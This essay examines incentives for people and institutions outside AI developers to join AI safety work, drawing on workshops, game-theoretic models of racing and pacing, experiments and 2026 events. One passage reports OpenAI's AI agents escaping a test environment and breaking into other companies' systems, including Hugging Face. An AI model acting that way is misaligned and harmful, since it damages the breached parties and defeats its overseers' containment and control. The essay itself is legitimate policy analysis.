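# Incentives that bring people and institutions outside AI companies into AI safety work

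## Who the outside actors are and why they are wanted

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against its builders' intentions. Developers (the companies and laboratories that build advanced AI systems) control most of what this work requires: the models, the computing power and the records of what has gone wrong. People and institutions that do not build such systems can also affect AI safety. These outside actors, or outsiders, include academics in other fields, auditors, insurers, investors, journalists and most of the world's governments. Nearly all of them have other work, so whether they take part depends a good deal on incentives, meaning what they gain by joining in and what they lose by staying away.

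An early call for such incentives followed a workshop in Prague on 29 May 2017. The AI Roadmap Institute, founded by the AI company GoodAI, held it to discuss how to keep the search for general AI (a system able to perform a broad range of intellectual tasks) from becoming a race in which developers neglect safety. *Avoiding the Precipice* (Afanasjeva, Feyereisl et al., 2017) concluded that encouraging the AI community to discuss and try to solve the problem was "necessary, however it might not be sufficient". It called for better and stronger incentives to involve actors beyond those who traditionally develop AI.

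Only six people took part. Four came from GoodAI, and the other two were Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and Martin Holec of Masaryk University. So most of the people calling for outside help worked at an AI company, though a small one. Marek Rosa, GoodAI's founder, described it in 2017 as a team of 20 researchers. The group expected the first general AI to give its owner a lead that rivals would struggle to close. They feared that developers competing for that lead would skimp on safety and break agreements with one another. They asked for help from behavioural economists, psychologists, sociologists, policymakers, game theorists and security experts. They also hoped that openness would prevent excessive regulation, a developer's reason for inviting outsiders in that a regulator or a campaigner might not share.

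A second workshop, in Tokyo on 13 October 2017, drew 14 participants, among them academics from Tokyo, Beijing and Cambridge, George Musser of *Scientific American*, and Jaan Tallinn, who has since become a major funder of AI safety. Rosa, Afanasjeva and Millership, who wrote up the meeting, added the fear that a small group would keep the benefits of the technology for itself. The participants asked who was missing from the discussion and who ought to be in it. For each main stakeholder, they asked what motivated it, what influence it had and what might lead it to cooperate. They left open some questions that are still among the hardest, including why anyone would enter an alliance and stay in it, and what happens if some actors refuse to cooperate or if nobody knows they exist. The participant list included nobody from an insurer, an audit firm or a regulator, which partly answers the question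 of who was missing. GoodAI used both workshops to prepare a prize competition on the same problem.

### The race and the problem of who pays

An AI race is competition to build more capable AI first, in which each competitor gains by spending less time on safety. Rosa and colleagues pointed out that a race can develop even among people who all want to help humanity, if each of them is in a hurry to do so. The Tokyo participants also considered whether a race is bad at all, since competition concentrates effort and tends to promote the best solutions. The organisers came to prefer "guiding" or "managing" the race to avoiding it. The worry is that competitors drop safety work to keep up, not that they compete.

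Economists would call much of that work a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they helped provide it. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because each person does better by leaving others to provide them. For example, six households might share a private road full of potholes. Each can put $100 into repairs, and every $100 of repairs saves each household $50 in car damage. If all six pay, each saves $300, for a gain of $200. But a household that doesn't pay while the other five do gains $250, and one that pays alone loses $50. Whatever its neighbours do, each household is $50 better off not paying, so if all six reason this way, the road doesn't get repaired.

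This is a collective action problem. Everyone would gain if everyone contributed, but each person does better by leaving the work to others. If a contributor gives up *c* to bring a benefit *b* to each of *n* people, including themselves, the problem arises whenever *b* < *c* < *nb*, because the group gains more than *c* but the contributor gains less.

A developer is in a somewhat worse position than a household. It pays for safety work that mostly benefits the public, and it may also fall behind a rival that did not pay. Outsiders face a version of the same problem. A psychologist who spends a year working out how people come to trust a faulty AI system helps everyone who uses one, but she gets only a tiny share of the benefit, and her university may have preferred a paper in her own field. She may therefore stay out of AI safety even if she cares about it.

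The road example also shows why an outsider with no relevant skill can matter. Suppose the bank that holds the six mortgages charges an extra $60 to any household that has not paid for repairs. Refusing now costs $60 and saves $50, so all six pay, even though the bank does no repairs itself. Much of the interest in insurers, investors and large customers rests on the hope that they could put similar financial pressure on developers, while academics and testers would do some of the safety work.

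### Who is responsible and who is exposed

The best recent evidence on how experts see this division comes from a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and then answer again. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk within their expertise, the experts rated seven types of actor from 1 to 5 on how vulnerable each was and on how responsible each was for addressing the risk.

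The experts gave their highest vulnerability and responsibility ratings to different groups. AI users and "affected stakeholders" (members of the public, consumers and employees subject to AI decisions) received median vulnerability ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, but affected stakeholders received only 2 to 3 for responsibility on most risks. Developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 to 5 for responsibility and typically 3 to 4 for vulnerability, because lawsuits, bad publicity and regulation can hurt them but the direct harm mostly falls on others. Governments, regulators and standards bodies also scored 4 to 5 for responsibility. The experts rated companies that supply computing power and data the least vulnerable, at 2 on most risks, and also gave them comparatively little responsibility.

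A gap like this is normal in dangerous industries, where airline passengers, for example, do not inspect engines. Saeri and colleagues note that in aviation, medicines and nuclear power, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties a reason to protect the exposed ones. They judge that comparable mechanisms for AI are "nascent or absent". They also describe developers' position as a collective action problem, much as the Prague group had. The experts placed competitive dynamics, the study's name for the AI race, among the five most severe risks. On average, they estimated a 16.6% chance that the race leads to catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and a 7% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective" countermeasures. Catastrophe here means, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

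The overall pattern deserves more weight than the exact percentages. The panel was made up of specialists in AI risk, who may worry more than average, and some had nominated themselves. 79% of the sample came from Europe or North America, and only 68 of the 272 declared expertise in competitive dynamics. The study is also not fully independent of the 2017 workshops, since Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of its many authors and Stephen Cave, who attended the Tokyo workshop, served as an expert, though two people are very unlikely to have changed the medians.

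A bigger limitation for studying outsiders is that the survey had no separate category for auditors, insurers, investors or journalists, so the ratings do not show how much responsibility the experts would have assigned to them. The survey also did not ask which countermeasures work. Saeri and colleagues object that bringing in more parties can backfire, because when many share a responsibility, each may assume that another will act, and then nobody does. They would keep primary responsibility with general-purpose developers and governance bodies and treat everyone else as an extra layer of defence. That seems right, so any scheme to involve outsiders should add pressure on developers without giving them someone else to blame.

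### What each outsider could bring

Outsiders can supply expertise, money, information, leverage (the power to make a developer's choice more or less attractive) or legitimacy (standing that leads others to accept a judgement). Few have more than two of these in significant amounts.

| Outside actor | What it can contribute | What keeps it away |
|---|---|---|
| Academics from other fields | Expertise in how people, institutions and incentives work | Careers reward work in the home discipline; AI projects often offer a narrow advisory role |
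| Independent testers | Information about flaws that a developer missed or kept quiet | Developers control access and can ban or sue testers |
| Auditors | Expertise in checking claims; legitimacy, if others trust their opinion | Few settled standards to check against; reliance on the developer for documents and often for fees |
| Insurers | Leverage through the price and terms of cover; money for victims | Little history of losses to set prices from; one disaster could exceed what they can pay |
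| Investors | Money, and leverage through the terms on which they provide it | They profit when capabilities grow fast and bear little of the harm to the public |
| Business customers | Leverage through contracts; information about failures in daily use | Most buy too little to sway a developer alone, and cannot easily judge what they buy |
| Journalists | Information, and the public pressure that can follow it | Secrecy, technical difficulty, and newsrooms short of time and money |
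| Civil society and religious bodies | Legitimacy as representatives of people whom AI affects | Few technical staff and no formal place in developers' decisions |
| Governments without leading developers | Legitimacy; leverage through law, public purchasing and access to their markets | The developers sit in other countries; fear of losing investment or access to the technology |

The obstacles in the right-hand column need different remedies. Money would help a newsroom but not a tester whom a developer has banned. Investors already have access and influence but lack a reason to use them for safety.

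Even for academics, research grants may not be the right incentive. *Reciprocal Collaboration*, a 2026 paper on joint work between AI researchers and the arts, humanities and social sciences, says that AI projects usually ask a scholar from another discipline to advise on one aspect and do not invite solutions that would affect the whole, an arrangement it likens to a parachute drop. Scholars interviewed or surveyed in this literature complain that they have few chances to be equal partners and that colleagues show little interest in any humanities discipline except philosophy. A scholar who is funded and included but has no influence over the research question might reasonably return to her own department.

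### How small the field still is

In 2017 a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the most detailed later count, put the field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. Roughly 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, governance, advocacy and related work. These figures are intuitive guesses based on each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

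The true number is probably higher. One reader noticed that each revision of the technical count had also raised the figures for past years, and inferred that the true count might be 50 to 100% higher than the current one, or 900 to 1,200 technical staff. Separately, 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 people whom the training organisation BlueDot Impact has reached now hold full-time AI safety roles. They are unlikely to make up nine-tenths of the field, so either the field is larger than 1,100 or the two sources define it differently.

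For comparison, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ on the order of 5,000 researchers, few of whom work on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The 2025 count attributes only about 110 of its 1,100 to Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta combined, though it may well miss staff there who work on safety part of the time.

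On those figures, nine-tenths of the field already works outside the biggest developers, but the Prague group mostly did not get what it wanted. These people work for specialist safety organisations, university AI groups, policy institutes and a few government bodies. No insurer, bank, accounting firm or newspaper appears in the lists, and the analysis labels ten of the roughly 600 technical staff as interdisciplinary. Fellowships also mostly train safety researchers. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that they will train around 2,000 in 2026, and only around 300 people for other roles.

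Funding has grown faster than staff. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The 13 funders in the main table of Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. These two totals count some money twice because some of the funders fund one another.

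These sums come from very few donors. Coefficient Giving accounts for more than half of the 2026 total, and most of its money comes from one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Tallinn supplied the rest. The OpenAI Foundation is the second-largest funder in the table, at an expected $250 million. It owns a large stake in OpenAI, so it is an outsider only in a loose sense.

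Funders now describe people as scarcer than money. Coefficient Giving says it has more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own staff time is the main limit on what it can do. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruiting post for the same organisation, says philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars in the next several years, but most of that money is waiting on a tiny number of advisers who can vet projects or find founders for them. Both documents are also job advertisements, so they may overstate the shortage. If they are even roughly right, an extra dollar buys less new safety work in 2026 than it would have in 2017, unless it comes with something that persuades a person from another profession to change what they work on.

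## Why talking about the race may not be enough

A discussion will change what a developer does only if people there believe the danger is real and expect their rivals to hold back too. Holding back must also bring more benefit than pressing on, and someone must carry out the decision. The Prague group wanted the AI community to discuss the race, but discussion mainly affects beliefs and expectations.

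Disbelief in AI's risks is probably the smallest obstacle by now. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he and his co-founders have grappled with those risks since the company began. Another warning adds little for people who already agree with it, including outsiders like the psychologist who cares about AI safety but stays in her own field.

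Expectations are harder, because someone can be worried and not know that their counterparts at other companies are worried too. Common knowledge helps here, meaning that everyone knows a thing, knows that the others know it, and so on. John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, gave this as his reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a public statement by employees of leading AI companies. Pacing means holding back the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

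Pacing AI development is difficult even for people who want to do it. The signatories wrote that the world lacks the technical and governance tools for it. Amodei adds that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to produce less.

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), by Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Jack Clark, lists five things that make developers more willing to cooperate. Talk can plausibly help with three: trust that rivals will reciprocate, awareness of what everyone gains from safe development, and awareness that one company's failure could hurt the whole industry. It does much less to change the other two, which are payoffs: how much a developer loses when a rival cuts corners, and how much it gains by cutting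 corners itself. The paper's examples of what can change these are rules and standards. EU law keeps electronics made with lead solder off the market, so a manufacturer that complies has little to fear from one that doesn't. A company that ignores the USB standard ends up with connectors that don't fit most devices.

### Cheap talk

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and it binds nobody. "We'll slow down if you do" is cheap talk unless a contract, a regulator or a visible sacrifice backs it. Cheap talk can still be useful, depending on whether the speaker would want to keep their word if the listener believed it. For example, two friends who want to have lunch together and don't much care where can settle it by text, because neither has any reason to lie.

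*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a prisoner's dilemma to set out the case for racing, which the paper rejects. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is what the 2017 workshops called general AI.) Each side scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each side therefore scores higher by racing, whatever the other does. Neither can learn anything from the other's promise to hold back, because each side would want its promise believed whether or not it was true.

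Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2.5, perhaps because it makes an accident likely. Racing is still the best reply to a rival who races, but holding back is now the best reply to a rival who holds back. A developer that puts probability *p* on its rival holding back expects 3*p* from holding back and 2 + 0.5*p* from racing, so it holds back if *p* is above 80%. A conversation that raises *p* from 60% to 90% would lead it to hold back instead of racing. In the original dilemma, it would race whatever the value of *p*. These numbers are illustrative, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put little weight on theirs beyond the order of the outcomes.

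So it matters a lot which of the two games developers are in. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes their situation as a prisoner's dilemma in its headline. If that is right, the employees' statement and similar efforts should achieve very little.

### When firms could either race or pace

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia give a less settled answer. They ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. In their model, each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable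 firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate called the hazard, and would end both firms' profits for good. Pausing does not remove the danger immediately, because existing capability stays risky until the threshold catches up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability *A*, facing a rival with capability *B*, earns profit at the rate exp(*αA* − *βB*). Its own progress raises its profit and its rival's progress lowers it, but *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms gain when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate *r*.

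Fudenberg and Koh then look for equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither firm can do better by changing only its own. In one candidate, both firms always race. In the other, called pacing, tied firms advance in step with the safety threshold, and a firm that is ahead may slow down to let the other catch up. Racing is the only equilibrium when the hazard is low, pacing is the only one when it is high, and both are equilibria in between.

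An example with made-up numbers shows where the boundaries come from. Suppose *g* = 0.5, *α* = 0.3, *β* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.25, with time in years. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and that both firms start level with each other on the threshold. If both pace, their profits grow at 0.5 × (0.3 − 0.1) = 0.1 with no risk. Discounted at 0.25, those profits are worth 1/(0.25 − 0.1), or about 6.7 times a year's current profit. If both race, their profits grow at 0.2, but the hazard adds to the discount rate, so racing is worth 1/(0.25 + hazard − 0.2) = 1/(0.05 + hazard). The two are equal at a hazard of 0.1, which is roughly a 9.5% chance of disaster each year. If the hazard is higher, pacing is worth more to both firms.

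| Hazard | Chance of disaster in a year of racing | Worth if both race | Worth if both pace | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4.9% | 10.0 | 6.7 | Racing only |
| 0.12 | 11.3% | 5.9 | 6.7 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.20 | 18.1% | 4.0 | 6.7 | Pacing only |

Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes (1 − *g*)*α*, which is 0.15 here. To see roughly why, suppose a firm is in the lead and its rival always races. If the leader stays on the threshold for two years, it ends up one unit of capability below where racing would have taken it, which cuts its later profits by about 26%. It also avoids two years of hazard, which at 0.15 would carry a 26% chance of disaster. Above 0.15, the leader therefore does better by slowing down for a while even if the rival never does. If both firms slow for two years, each loses only about 18% of its later profits, because it gains from its rival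 being less advanced. That loss equals the chance of disaster over two years at a hazard of 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.15, racing is still an equilibrium although both firms would do better if both slowed, and this range exists only because each firm's progress reduces the other's profits.

Talk is useful in that range. At a hazard of 0.12, both firms would rather pace, but a firm that slows down while its rival races gives up its lead for only a short period of safety. If a conversation convinces each firm that the other will pace, both can switch from the racing equilibrium to the pacing one, and neither then wants to go back, because leaving would set off a race. At a hazard of 0.05, promises don't help, because either firm can secure at least the racing payoff by racing, and that is worth more than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh show that permanent pacing is not an equilibrium there, even if the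 firms can threaten to punish each other for past conduct of any kind.

The talk also has to come early enough. If both firms are already above the threshold, pacing means pausing until safety catches up, while profits stay flat and the risk continues. In the example with a hazard of 0.12, Fudenberg and Koh's formula implies that tied firms prefer pausing to racing only if the pause is shorter than about seven months. At a hazard of 0.2, they would accept a pause of up to about two years.

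Secrecy also makes pacing harder. If firms can work on new models in private before deploying them, one can break the agreement and build a lead before its rival finds out. At a hazard of 0.12, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about three years between development and discovery, but at 0.105 the limit is only about eight months. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a developer could shorten the delay.

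Outsiders can also change the hazard levels at which pacing becomes possible and racing stops being an equilibrium. If more safety research raised *g* from 0.5 to 0.7, those levels would be 0.06 and 0.09 respectively. Firms facing a hazard of 0.12, which previously needed to agree on pacing, would then have no stable way to race.

None of this shows which range real developers are in. The firms in the model know the hazard, whereas real ones argue about it. That gives talk a second use, because good evidence that the hazard is 0.12 and not 0.05 would change which game the firms think they are playing. The speaker would need evidence that developers trust, not just a promise. The hazard in the model also includes only the danger to the firms' own profits. A disaster that killed a million people but left both firms in business would not count, so developers could be in the racing-only range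 while the public faces a far larger danger. But executives who care about the public for its own sake would find pacing easier than it is in the model.

*g* may also not stay fixed when capabilities slow. One of the better arguments for racing, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, is that safety researchers need more capable systems to study. If so, pacing would slow safety down too, and firms could wait a long time for it to catch up. Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when studying AI models to learn about dangerous ones was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn plenty from current models, and that spending an extra year or two studying them could greatly reduce the risk.

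### How people behaved in a small race

In the model, firms work out their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a simpler race on people recruited online and analysed data from 338 participants in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which it had a 20% chance of ending each round, for an average of nine rounds. The player who had gone further won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they tied.

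A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a player who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback.

The researchers' two preregistered hypotheses both failed. Players chose Unsafe about equally often under the 60% and 90% caps (the 10% group was added later), and a separate test of risk appetite did not predict who would play Unsafe. The rules of the game may explain part of the first result. In a nine-round race under the 90% cap, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize and takes only a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 points. Getting slightly ahead is tempting under any of the caps,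 even though two players who always choose Unsafe under the 90% cap expect only about 7 points each.

The more interesting findings came from unplanned analyses. People were more likely to play Unsafe when their opponent had just done so. In the fullest version of the analysis, the odds of playing Unsafe rose by about 80% for a player who was level in the race and had just played Safe. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to do so later. The evidence for an effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. The estimated effect is just significant (p = 0.048) if the analysis accounts for each player's first move, and not significant (p = 0.113) if it doesn't. The researchers warn against reading any of these results as the effect of one round's choice on the next, because every choice depends on all the earlier rounds.

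Only the cap varied between groups, so the experiment does not show what talking would have done. It does suggest two reasons talking may not be enough. If people respond mainly to a rival's last move, they will probably abandon a promise to be safe once a rival makes an unsafe move. And if being behind does encourage risk, the developer in second or third place will find an agreement hardest to keep, however sincere the leader is.

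### When talk works

In laboratory games, talk increases cooperation far more than a strict reading of cheap talk would suggest. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against a chatbot running on GPT-5.2. Without conversation, people cooperated in 49% of rounds. One exchange of messages before the first round raised that to 84%, and the effect did not fade with experience. Chatting before every round added less than one more percentage point. People who chatted before every round with another person instead of the AI cooperated about 8 points less, but by the last three games the gap was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

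Even without messages, cooperation could be worthwhile in these games because each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. Against a partner who would cooperate until betrayed and then never again, steady cooperation would earn 150 points on average, while betrayal in the first round would earn only 105. But two players who both expected betrayal had no reason to cooperate. The messages therefore helped people choose the better of two equilibria, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. The chatbot was also unusually reliable. It cooperated in the first round of at least nine games in ten, whether or not it could chat, and rarely defected first.

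Older evidence suggests that talk can do more than this. Anwar and Georgalos cite social psychology research in which letting a group discuss a dilemma sharply reduced defection, largely because people made commitments and then kept them. They also mention recent work in which communication increased cooperation with AI models in games played only once, where a purely selfish player has nothing to gain by keeping a promise. In their own experiment, people almost always kept their promises to cooperate but carried out their threats to punish only about half the time. That could be a problem for pacing, which depends on each firm expecting that cheating would start a race, although developers would probably be more willing to race than students are to punish a chatbot.

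It is much less certain that companies keep promises as people do. People feel bad when they break a promise, but a company can replace the executive who made it, and its investors may insist on that. Players in laboratory games also see exactly what their partner did, start afresh every few minutes, and have only a little money at stake.

Talk may also change a developer's payoffs if the people talking have something it needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and sometimes sees the same thing with customers and the media. The account is self-serving, since he runs Anthropic, and he names no practice that spread this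 way. The mechanism is still believable, because skilled researchers are scarce and a company loses something each time one turns down a job. When more than a thousand employees sign a statement, management has some reason to listen even if the statement binds nobody.

### From a statement to a six-week delay

The employees' statement, published in July 2026, warned that AI companies could be close to automating AI research, and that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. By September, 1,386 people had signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

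OpenAI's management also supported it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios. In its endorsement, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the company placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future", with no date that would have required it to act at the time.

Amodei's first essay followed in September. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators employee-level access, that companies in democratic countries coordinate on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators access, which it could do alone. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably.

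On 30 November Amodei announced in his second essay that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a very large body of data. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported the delay the same day. Within five months, public talk about pacing had led to a developer delaying the training of a model.

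Other events came between the talk about the race and the decisions to slow down. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause training. In September Amodei gave two reasons for his decision to slow down, the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was beginning to improve itself. He borrowed the employees' phrase and linked to their statement, but did not list it as a reason. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training partly in response to the employees' letter and the concerns behind it, and that both were said to be working on more powerful models. It seems likely that the statement made slowing down easier to defend in public, but that the incident was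 a stronger reason for doing it.

The delay may also have achieved little. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that in the group's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's other research continues. The group expects more from another of Amodei's commitments, to wait 14 days before using a new model for AI research. It estimates that if Anthropic did this throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later.

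Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He and the forecasters could both be right, since a company can lose part of its lead through a delay that barely changes when dangerous AI arrives. The size of the loss also matters for credibility. A sacrifice is more convincing than a promise because an insincere company would be less willing to sacrifice anything. Rivals can learn something from the delay if Anthropic really lost part of its lead, but not much if it lost only two or three days.

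Outsiders couldn't readily check whether the announced pause changed Anthropic's plans. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), asked whether the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and been about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that a false claim this public would tempt someone inside the company to expose it. That offers some protection, but it depends on an employee taking a considerable personal risk.

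Others doubt that the leading developers will slow down much. Martin argues in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Axios linked roughly 40% of the US stock market to the AI boom and noted the fear that a pause would hand the lead to China. Karpf grants that competition makes the risks worse but questions whether the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for restraint. Amodei may be sincere, but a rival still has to consider that the leader gains the most if everyone slows down at once and keeps their places.

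### When talk feeds the race

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who both took part in the 2017 workshops, warned in 2018 that the rhetoric of an AI race could help bring one about. Fernández Domingos and Han cite their paper among work arguing that such rhetoric can undermine cooperation on responsible AI. It does this by changing what developers expect of their rivals. In the illustrative game with the 80% threshold, a developer that is 85% sure its rival will hold back also holds back. If speeches about winning lower its confidence to 75%, it races, even though the technology and the payoffs are the same.

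People in AI companies and the US government have often talked about the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Altman and Amodei both said democratic countries needed to develop AGI before authoritarian ones. OpenAI cited the race with China when arguing against some AI rules, such as limits on using copyrighted material. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and the government's 2025 AI Action Plan had "Winning the Race" in its title.

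Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing might make sense against an opponent who is certain to race, but that no opponent is certain to, and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. They did not think a race to AGI was under way yet in 2025. A critic could reply that the rhetoric only describes a competition that already existed for commercial and military reasons. There isn't enough evidence to tell which view is right. The race experiment gives the warning a little support, since players seemed to take more risks when they were behind, which is how a message that "we are falling behind" describes the listener's position. But the experiment didn't test the effect of speeches.

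Calls for restraint can contain the same message. In his November essay, Amodei argues for slowing down and also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He may well believe both, but a reader in Beijing has reason to pay more attention to the second. China had already called the pacing appeal a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026). The appeal might be easier to believe from someone with no lead to protect, though that person couldn't offer to slow down in exchange.

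## What makes an outsider take part

Someone with no lead to protect also has less reason to get involved. An outsider takes part if the expected benefit of its work, plus any private reward, is greater than the cost:

*q* × *V* + *R* > *C*

Here *q* is how much the outsider's work changes the chance of a good outcome, *V* is how much the outsider values that outcome, *R* is a reward the outsider receives only by taking part, and *C* is the cost of taking part, including the value of the other work the outsider gives up.

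Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good outcome is worth £1,000,000 to the psychologist who could study people's trust in faulty AI systems, and that her study would raise its chance by 1 in 100,000. Her expected benefit is £10. If the time would cost her £20,000, she is £19,990 short. A lecture that made her ten times as concerned would raise her expected benefit to £100 and close only £90 of that gap, while a £20,000 grant would close all of it.

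The economist Mancur Olson gave the classic version of this argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He held that rational people in a large group will not work for a shared goal unless someone compels them or offers each of them a separate reward, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Discussion can produce that agreement, but it gives the psychologist little more reason to take part.

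The public has much more at stake than an individual outsider does. Saeri and colleagues give a $100 billion loss as one example of a catastrophe. Cutting the chance of that loss by 1 in 100,000 is worth $1 million, so a government or a funder acting for the public could cover her costs many times over and still gain more than it spent. This assumes the 1 in 100,000 figure is right, but nobody can measure a change that small.

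### Who joins without a reward

With her other numbers unchanged, the psychologist would join unpaid only if her stake were more than £2 billion. She will never have a stake that large, but a large insurer or a government might. More influence would have the same effect as a larger stake. With a stake of £1 million, she would join if her work changed the chance of a good outcome by more than two percentage points. Nearly all researchers have less influence than that, but a minister deciding whether to license a model, or a journalist holding leaked test results, might have enough.

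Some ways of taking part take almost no effort. Olson noticed that millions of people vote for a party to which they would never give money or time, and suggested that people ignore burdens below some threshold. Signing an open letter probably falls below it. Small requests can bring in a lot of people, but a signature usually achieves less than a year of research.

Moral motives can enter the calculation in two ways. If the psychologist would feel guilty about staying out, or proud of helping, that feeling works like a private reward because it depends on her own choice. She may also care what happens to other people, which raises *V*. Caring ten times more about her own future made almost no difference, but the £2 billion she needs comes to only 25p for each of the world's 8 billion people. If she values each stranger's safety at even that much, she has reason to join.

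Olson doubted that unselfishness would help. He thought a rational altruist would not make a sacrifice too small for anyone to notice, and compared someone who did to a man trying to hold back a flood with a pail. The comparison suits contributions that are certain to do a little good better than it suits AI safety work, where a contribution may have a tiny chance of doing enormous good. In a footnote on utopian movements, Olson accepted that a minuscule chance of a large enough benefit could justify the sacrifice.

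Reasoning like this probably explains much of the existing field. It would be a weak way to recruit many more outsiders, because few people plan their careers around a chance of 1 in 100,000, and those who do should also ask whether another cause offers better odds. Institutions are even harder to persuade this way, because the people who run them, such as an insurer's directors, may feel a duty to help but are spending other people's money.

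### Small groups and selective incentives

In Olson's account, a member of a group will pay for a shared benefit alone if its own gain is larger than the full cost. Suppose a set of safety tests costs £1 million and would save insurers £20 million in claims. Any insurer that would receive more than 5% of the savings does better by paying for the tests itself than by going without them. If 1,000 equal insurers shared the savings, each would get £20,000 and none would pay. Large groups also spend more on organising themselves, and nobody notices if one member does nothing.

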